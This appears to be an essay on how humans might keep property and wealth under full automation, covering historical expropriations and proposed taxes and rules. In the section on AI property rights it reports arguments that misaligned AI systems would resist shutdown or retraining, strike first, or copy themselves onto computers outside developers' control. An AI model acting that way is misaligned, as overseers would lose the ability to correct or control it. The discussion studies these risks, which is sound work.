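Native Americans are the most discouraging example of people who owned things that stronger neighbours wanted, and the Cherokee are the hardest case for anyone who trusts shared law to protect property. By 1830 the Cherokee were farming, published a newspaper, and had a written constitution and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty that gave up the land for $5 million. Soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people to move west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

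Assadi argues that this wasn't even in America's interest. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without suffering. Andrew Jackson abandoned that policy. Assadi attributes this to racist ideology and to the government's lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to believe American promises, which made later wars more costly.

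Most of the later losses of Native American land were legal. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots and let the government sell the rest. Many of the new owners then sold their plots or lost them for unpaid taxes. Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

The parallel with AI is close in some ways. A fast-growing population wanted the same land, had better technology and wrote the rules. It also singled out one group, and white farmers didn't start to doubt their own titles when the Cherokee lost theirs. The main difference is that the two economies were largely separate. Few settlers had savings in anything the Cherokee owned, whereas humans and AI owners might hold shares in the same companies. Assadi thinks total expropriation is most likely when a powerful society suddenly meets one it shares no institutions with,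 as in Tasmania in the nineteenth century. The British in India, by contrast, left some royal houses with their lands until 1948.

Britain's landed aristocracy shared a country, a legal system and a Parliament with the people who overtook it. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap American grain, and the price of wheat fell by more than half between 1877 and 1894. Voters who owned no land gained influence, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto laws. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949, and many families sold land to pay the tax.

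The aristocrats lost their dominance to new industries and new taxes, and hardly any of their property was seized outright. Something similar could happen to human rentiers as growth moved into companies they didn't own and into politics they didn't control. But the aristocrats could take jobs, invest in railways or marry an industrialist's daughter, and the new rich often wanted to join them. Their descendants mostly live longer and more comfortably than a lord did in 1800, and some are still very rich. Humans who fell behind AI owners couldn't take a better job or marry into the winning side. The French nobility fared worse during the Revolution. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question posted on LessWrong, uses their case to ask about AI, because anyone who saves for the future assumes they'll have legal recourse if somebody takes their shares.

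People who expect humans to keep their property often cite the Amish, a Christian group that rejects much modern technology. The Amish population of North America has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000. The surrounding society could easily take their farms but has instead made exceptions for them. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. The Amish are probably safer because other religious groups would fear being next if the government stopped respecting Amish beliefs.

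But the Amish work hard and sell what they make. They save enough to buy more land for their many children. Where farmland has become too expensive, many have moved to cheaper counties or taken up trades such as carpentry. Under full automation, humans couldn't earn the money for new land by working, so they could only keep what they already had.

Pensioners are closest to Hanson's own comparison, and governments have taken retirement savings several times. Argentina nationalised about $30 billion in private pension funds in 2008. From 2010, Hungary took over most of about $14 billion in private pension savings by telling savers that they would otherwise lose their future state pensions. Neither seizure caused anything like the collapse that followed the Bolsheviks' policies, which suggests that a government can take one kind of property from one group without severe economic damage. In the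 United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers don't have a property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them.

American pensioners have kept their benefits largely because they vote. In 2024 about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Pensioners also tend to keep what they own. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are Older Americans Spoiling the Economy for Everyone Else* (2026) mentions a study in which only about 2% of eligible homeowners had a reverse mortgage, a loan that lets older people spend the value of their house while living in it. If future humans were equally reluctant to part with land, they would be less likely to lose it through voluntary sales.

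In these cases, groups did well when they had votes, useful work or relatives among the powerful, and the Cherokee in the 1830s had less of all three than the other groups. Humans would begin the transition to full automation in a much stronger position than the Cherokee, because they would own nearly everything and control every government. If the pessimists are right that people will gradually lose both their work and the influence of their votes, their position will become more like that of the Cherokee over time, and shared financial markets will be the main protection they have left.

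### Can an AI system own anything in 2026?

AI systems are still property in law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that these systems belong to the companies that make them and have no rights or duties. Nobody can enforce a contract with an AI system itself, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it at will. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a machine could not count as the inventor on a patent application because an inventor must be a person. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person.

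An AI system could decide what happens to assets even while a person or a company holds the legal title, much like the systems in the earlier example that never pay their human shareholders a dividend. A program can hold the secret key to a Bitcoin wallet, so that nobody else can spend the money in it. A company counts as a legal person and can own almost anything, and since 2021 Wyoming has allowed one type of company to have an algorithm as its manager.

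### Would AI ownership make humans safer?

Salib and Goldstein think present law makes violent conflict more likely between humans and capable AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. A company that discovers such a system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, so the system has good reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained. Each side does best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace.

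"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. No court could enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, because nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, and a long series of these may be worth more than wiping out the other side. In the table, which uses made-up numbers to illustrate the reasoning, trade is worth three extra points to each side.

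| What the two sides do | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 points each | 6 points each |
| One attacks a peaceful rival | Attacker 4, victim 0 | Attacker 4, victim 0 |
| Both attack | 1 point each | 1 point each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. With trade, a side that expects peace gets six points by staying peaceful and only four by attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

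The result also depends on humans having something to sell. If trade with humans were worth less than one point to the AI side, attacking would again be its better option. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. But as with the doctor's $2 appointments, trade can continue when one side contributes almost nothing. Owning land doesn't solve this problem, because an AI system that killed the owners would lose their work but keep their land. If it only wanted the land, it would gain little from continuing to pay rent.

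Assadi avoids this difficulty because his argument doesn't require humans to be useful. An AI system with savings would have something to lose if property became insecure, even if someone else's was taken first. He also expects companies to try harder to give AI systems good values if those systems can own property. If an AI system could keep its wages, its developer would recover the cost of training only if the system wanted to pay it back. And if AI systems had no rights, their shared grievance would create the division between them and humans that he hopes to avoid. He points to Haiti, where the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after the slave revolt.

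Another argument is that AI systems will look for some way to pursue their goals whether or not the law provides one. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes two options for a system whose goals differ from its developers'. It could copy itself to computers the developers don't control, or it could ask for legal freedoms such as the right to own property, which is easier for everyone else to live with.

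In Korinek's model, by contrast, humans are safest when AI systems have no property rights. Both arguments can be right because they concern different dangers. Ownership gives AI systems a reason not to start a war, but it also lets them accumulate land and capital in peacetime. The small stake that reassures Assadi would grow if the AI systems that owned it saved more than people do. In the earlier example, AI systems that started with 1% of all wealth owned half of it after about a century.

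Mowshowitz thinks there is no comfortable choice about whether AI systems should have property rights, because an economy run by them would barely function if they couldn't own or trade anything. This argument seems too strong for 2026, when companies own the assets and AI systems do business on their behalf. It would be more convincing if AI systems ran most companies and humans could no longer follow what they did.

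The case for waiting to give AI systems property is that the decision would be hard to reverse. People who later regretted it would have to take the property back by law or by force, which would show all AI systems with property that a majority can single out one group of owners and take what they own.

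## Which rules could keep a human share?

A government could let AI systems own property but limit what they buy, how fast they accumulate wealth and how many votes their copies have. Some of these limits could apply to very rich humans too. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules against most of the ways people might lose their share, and many of these rules would slow growth.

### Land that humans may not sell

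In the earlier example, a family that valued its field at $20,000 would gladly sell it to a more patient AI owner for $100,000. Korinek and Stiglitz would forbid the sale. Humans start out owning some of the land and other fixed factors, and a ban on transferring these to AI systems would let humans keep using them, however expensive they became. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation". Because people use energy up, the economists would give humans permanent rights to a regular supply.

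People could still profit from AI under a ban on selling land. A family could lease its field to a solar company one year at a time, at a rent that rose with demand. But a 999-year lease paid in advance is effectively a sale, so the ban would have to cover long leases and probably loans secured on the rent. The ban would not help people who owned no land to begin with.

Owners might also press the government to lift the ban, since land is worth less to them if they can't sell it or borrow against it. The Dawes Act barred Native Americans from selling their new plots for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials end the ban early for owners they judged competent, and many of those owners soon lost their land.

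### An income that follows the price of land

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest an alternative: paying people an income that is regularly adjusted to the prices of land and energy. A fixed income wouldn't protect them. Suppose a person receives $20,000 a year and their upkeep costs $17,000. Of that, $8,000 goes on housing, food and fuel, which depend on land and energy, and $9,000 on things that AI makes cheaper. If the first group of prices rises by 6% a year and the second falls by 5%, upkeep costs $19,700 after ten years and $28,900 after twenty, when the income covers little more than two thirds of it.

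Linking the income to the official price index could make matters worse. If housing, food and fuel made up only a fifth of the index, the index would fall by 7% over those twenty years, and so would the payment.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) warn in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a fixed payment would also become trivial next to everyone else's income. If output grew by 18% a year, a payment that started at 10% of average income would be less than 0.4% of it after twenty years. They suggest linking the payment to total output or to the stock of capital. That would prevent relative marginalisation, and absolute marginalisation too as long as rents rose no faster than output.

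An income equal to the rent on one hectare is worth as much as a hectare its owner can't sell, but a government can stop paying an income more easily than it can take land. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and state law sets the amount with a formula based on the fund's earnings. Since 2016 the state has usually paid less than the formula requires, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that it could pay less. Growiec and colleagues report that no country has permanently adopted a basic income for everyone.

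### Four taxes

A government that pays people an income has to raise the money. The table compares the main proposals.

| Tax on | Effect on growth | How owners could avoid it | Limit on revenue | Does wealth still concentrate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and natural resources | None, if it leaves improvements alone | They can't move the land | The resource share of income | Yes, in machines |
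| Capital | Slows it | Invest abroad or save less | Depends on how much capital stays | More slowly; a steeply progressive tax could stop it |
| Consumption | Little | Reinvest instead of spending | Depends on how much owners consume | Yes |
| Large inheritances | Probably small | Use trusts, or never die | The wealth that people leave | More slowly among humans, and as before among AI owners |

A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, and landlords can't take their land overseas. Korinek and Lockwood would tax radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets in the same way. They are more cautious about rare earths, because a heavy tax could discourage companies from looking for new deposits. It can also be hard to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

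Trammell and Patel see a bigger problem, which is that a resource tax can't raise more than the resource share of income, about 5% now. If a field earns $1,000 a year and the tax on it is $1,200, nobody will want to own it.

That is too little to limit inequality, but it could become enough to live on. If average income were $80,000, taxing away all resource rents would give each person $4,000 a year. With output growing by 18% a year and a constant population, the payment would reach $17,000 in about nine years. The tax would also raise more as land and energy ran short and their share of income grew, which is when people would need it most. A land tax therefore seems to protect people well against absolute marginalisation but poorly against relative marginalisation.

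### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital. They think nearly everything else would fail to contain inequality.

A flat tax on capital can fail to preserve humans' share of wealth, even if they receive all the revenue. In the earlier example, humans saved half of a 10% return and AI owners saved 95%. Suppose a government takes 2% of all capital each year and pays the money to humans. AI wealth then grows by 7.6% a year, down from 9.5%. If humans spend the payments, they still end up owning almost nothing, although they receive a fifth of all capital income for as long as the tax lasts. If they save half of the payments, their share of wealth eventually settles at about 28%.

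The example also shows that a tax that reduces saving can permanently lower the growth rate, because growth in an automated economy comes mainly from accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth in order to limit inequality.

Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of the tax while they still earned wages. If savers insist on the same return after tax, they invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Suppose output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3) and starts at 100, with 67 going to workers. A 20% tax on capital income eventually shrinks the capital stock by 28% and wages by 11%. Workers then earn 59.6, and the tax raises 6.0. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they have 65.6, slightly less than before.

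The objection is a good reason not to rely on capital taxes too early. It matters less as wages approach zero, because workers then have little wage income left to lose.

Owners could also move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a 5% return, it would take about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it would take at most a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need a trained local workforce, and might operate in international waters or in space. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would leave people free to consume their wealth instead of investing it.

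The choice of what to tax matters too. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI software, such as a charge per unit of text a model produces, to become less useful over time. Software is easy to copy, so under full automation they expect most income to go to the owners of scarce chips and robots. A tax on profits wouldn't prevent the excessive automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. If automating a task adds $10 to a firm's profit, a 40% tax still leaves $6, so the firm still automates it. A charge on each automated task could change that decision.

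### Taxing spending and inheritance

A constant tax on consumption takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less. Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as the main tax for a period when wages are shrinking but humans still consume most of what the economy produces.

However, the owners who save the most would pay the smallest share of their income. If the tax takes 20% of all spending, humans who spend half their income pay 10% of it, and AI owners who spend a twentieth of theirs pay 1%. An AI owner's spending might also be hard to tax, because buying electricity for itself looks much like a business expense. Trammell and Patel point out that a flat consumption tax doesn't harm growth but would eventually leave all capital with the most patient savers.

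Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI owners' capital directly once those owners use most of the economy's output. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future consumption, about 4% a year. If $100 of AI capital grows to $120 in a year, a 4% tax gives humans $4.80, and the payment then grows by about 15% a year. A 10% tax gives them $12, but this grows by only 8% a year, so the lower tax pays more after about 14 years. If people were less willing to wait for higher consumption, the best rate in this example would be nearer 11%. Either way, the government would need the power to collect money every year from an entity that owned the whole economy.

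Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. An inheritance tax therefore probably does less to discourage saving than other capital taxes do.

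An inheritance tax used alone would break up human fortunes and leave AI fortunes intact, because AI owners need not die. It would fall hardest on families like the small group of humans in the saving example, who saved as much as AI owners and so kept the human share from falling below about half.

### Shares for everyone

Universal basic capital would make everyone a part-owner of capital, whereas taxing owners and paying out the money leaves ownership unchanged. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Garman that would make large companies transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund. The fund would then give everyone equal "supershares". To discourage companies from moving abroad, each company's contribution would depend on how much it sold in the country.

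Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell these holdings or buy more of them, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. This resembles Korinek and Stiglitz's rule for land, but machines differ from land because other investors can build more of them. Suppose the public fund starts with 20% of all capital and pays out everything it earns, while the rest of the capital grows by 9.5% a year. After 25 years the fund owns just over 2%. To keep its share, it would have to reinvest or keep receiving new shares as companies grew, and the second option is another kind of capital tax.

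The United States took a small step in this direction in 2025, with a law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into American shares and normally can't be withdrawn before the child turns 18. At 5% a year, it would grow to about $2,400 by then, less than 1% of the $260,000 needed to cover the gap between a $4,000 wage and upkeep.

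### Making the fastest savers spend

A minimum spending rule would act directly on the gap between patient and impatient owners. Trammell and Patel suggest extending to individuals the kind of rule that requires American foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year. If every owner in the saving example had to spend at least 5% of their wealth each year, AI wealth would grow by 5% a year, as fast as human wealth. Humans would keep their 99% indefinitely, without the government collecting any money. But the economy would grow only about half as fast as the AI owners' wealth would have grown without the rule.

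The difficulty is defining spending. Trammell and Patel expect some people to "spend" on things that are really investments, such as research. An AI system would have even more opportunity to do this. If it bought faster chips to think with, it would be hard to tell whether the purchase was consumption or investment.

They also mention the opposite rule, a maximum spending rate. It would stop people from using up assets that they and their descendants would have to live on forever. Many workers already face a similar limit, because their pension systems don't allow early withdrawals. A spending cap would be less intrusive than a ban on selling land, because people could still exchange one asset for another, but officials would have to tell poor families that they couldn't spend their own money.

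Some owners grow richer than others because their investments earn higher returns, even if they save no more. To narrow that gap, Trammell and Patel would make it easier for small investors to pool their money, and use regulation or taxes to encourage fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. This might help ordinary people keep up with rich ones, but it wouldn't slow down an AI owner who could buy the same shares.

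### Limits on copying

A rule that treats everyone equally can undermine itself if AI systems qualify for payments or votes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems whose interests matter morally as much as a human's. If each received the same basic income as a human, which seems fair, unrestricted copying would dilute the payment, like any income shared equally per head, until it fell below a human's upkeep cost and towards a machine's. Paying according to need wouldn't help humans, since the money that kept one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

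Suppose a country has 100 million people and one million digital minds, and divides $2 trillion a year equally among them. The number of people stays constant and the number of digital minds doubles every year.

| Years from the start | Digital minds | Payment each, if the fund stays the same | Payment each, if the fund grows by 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $19,800 | $19,800 |
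| 5 | 32 million | $15,200 | $34,700 |
| 10 | 1 billion | $1,800 | $9,300 |
| 15 | 33 billion | $61 | $730 |

With a growing fund, the payment rises at first, so the rule could seem to work for several years. The payment then collapses if the fund grows by less than 100% a year. Under one person, one vote, digital minds would also hold a majority of votes from the seventh year and could change the payments or the property laws.

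Shulman and Bostrom conclude that society would have to favour humans or restrict copying. They don't think restrictions need be unfair. They argue that governments would also limit human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. One option is to make anyone who creates a digital mind first deposit enough money to support it. If its upkeep were $1,000 a year and the deposit earned 5%, the deposit would have to be $20,000 per copy. A rich owner could still pay for millions of loyal voters, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their own vote with their copies. If an AI system made 999 copies of itself, it and each copy would then have a thousandth of a vote.

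These rules work only if officials can find the copies. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept that governments would have to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a machine, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else. Officials would also have to decide how much a copy could change before it counted as a new individual with its own vote.

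Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They expect advanced AI to create so much wealth that humans could live extremely well on this share. That looks doubtful if the resources are limited to Earth's. By the two earlier estimates, energy use can grow about a thousandfold or five-thousandfold before it reaches the sunlight limit, so 0.01% of the total would be only about a tenth or a half of what humanity uses now. The compromise makes sense only if humans also get a share of resources beyond Earth. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a much larger human share, perhaps 10%.

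A government could also limit how many machines anyone builds, whether or not machines have rights. Growiec and colleagues describe Plan A, a scenario that Larsen and others published in 2026. Countries would agree to cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend" from the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues see this as similar to a capital tax, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build. A strict cap would go further than a tax because it would fix the supply of machines. Their number could no longer grow until each machine earned only its upkeep cost, and the public would collect the earnings above that cost through the price of the permits. The scarcity of machines would also support human wages.

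### Keeping human work useful

Korinek lists three long-run options for a world where humans and machines compete for scarce resources: a human reservation, a guaranteed subsistence income, and steering technology. Steering could, for instance, favour tools that make workers more productive over machines that replace them.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* suggests requiring research proposals to assess how an invention would affect different kinds of worker, and giving workers' representatives a say in which technology their company buys. Taxes can also steer AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by Growiec and the same two colleagues, finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

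Trammell and Patel call it "hopeless" to try to keep human labour essential forever. They agree that governments can influence which technologies companies develop, but if this keeps labour essential, wages keep rising, and so does the reward for replacing workers. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and a machine could do the same job for $100,000 a year. If the wage grows by 3% a year, the machine becomes cheaper after about 17 years, even if its price never falls.

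In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) are much more favourable to steering but reach a compatible conclusion. In their model, the benefits of steering at first grow as technology makes labour less valuable, especially where the welfare system works badly. Past a certain point the benefits decline, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering may therefore be most useful for giving people more years of good wages, during which they could buy assets and governments could set up the other rules.

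### Competition between countries

Any rule that slows growth has a further drawback if other countries don't adopt it. Suppose two countries start with equal wealth. One has the minimum spending rule and grows by 5% a year, and the other grows by 9.5%. After 50 years the first country has about a tenth of their combined wealth. Its people may have kept nearly all of their own economy, but the other country is now much richer and could buy their land, ignore their objections or threaten them.

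Tax havens have rarely been very dangerous, because a country with few workers remained a small economy even if it attracted a lot of money. Larger countries could easily put pressure on it. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel warn that with full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined, and they could then no longer punish it.

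A worldwide agreement would solve this problem, but a powerful country has good reason to ask for an exception. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 accepted that American companies should be exempt from its main provisions, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes. Trammell and Patel have what they call a tenuous hope that AI will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

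Land taxes and bans on selling land would probably survive this competition best, since they needn't slow growth or drive machines abroad. But they cover only the land within a country's borders. Bostrom and Shulman note that nearly all the resources in the solar system are in space, where existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework, and that a society with access to them could quickly become far larger than one without. Humans could keep half of the Earth's surface permanently and still see their share of all resources fall to almost nothing.
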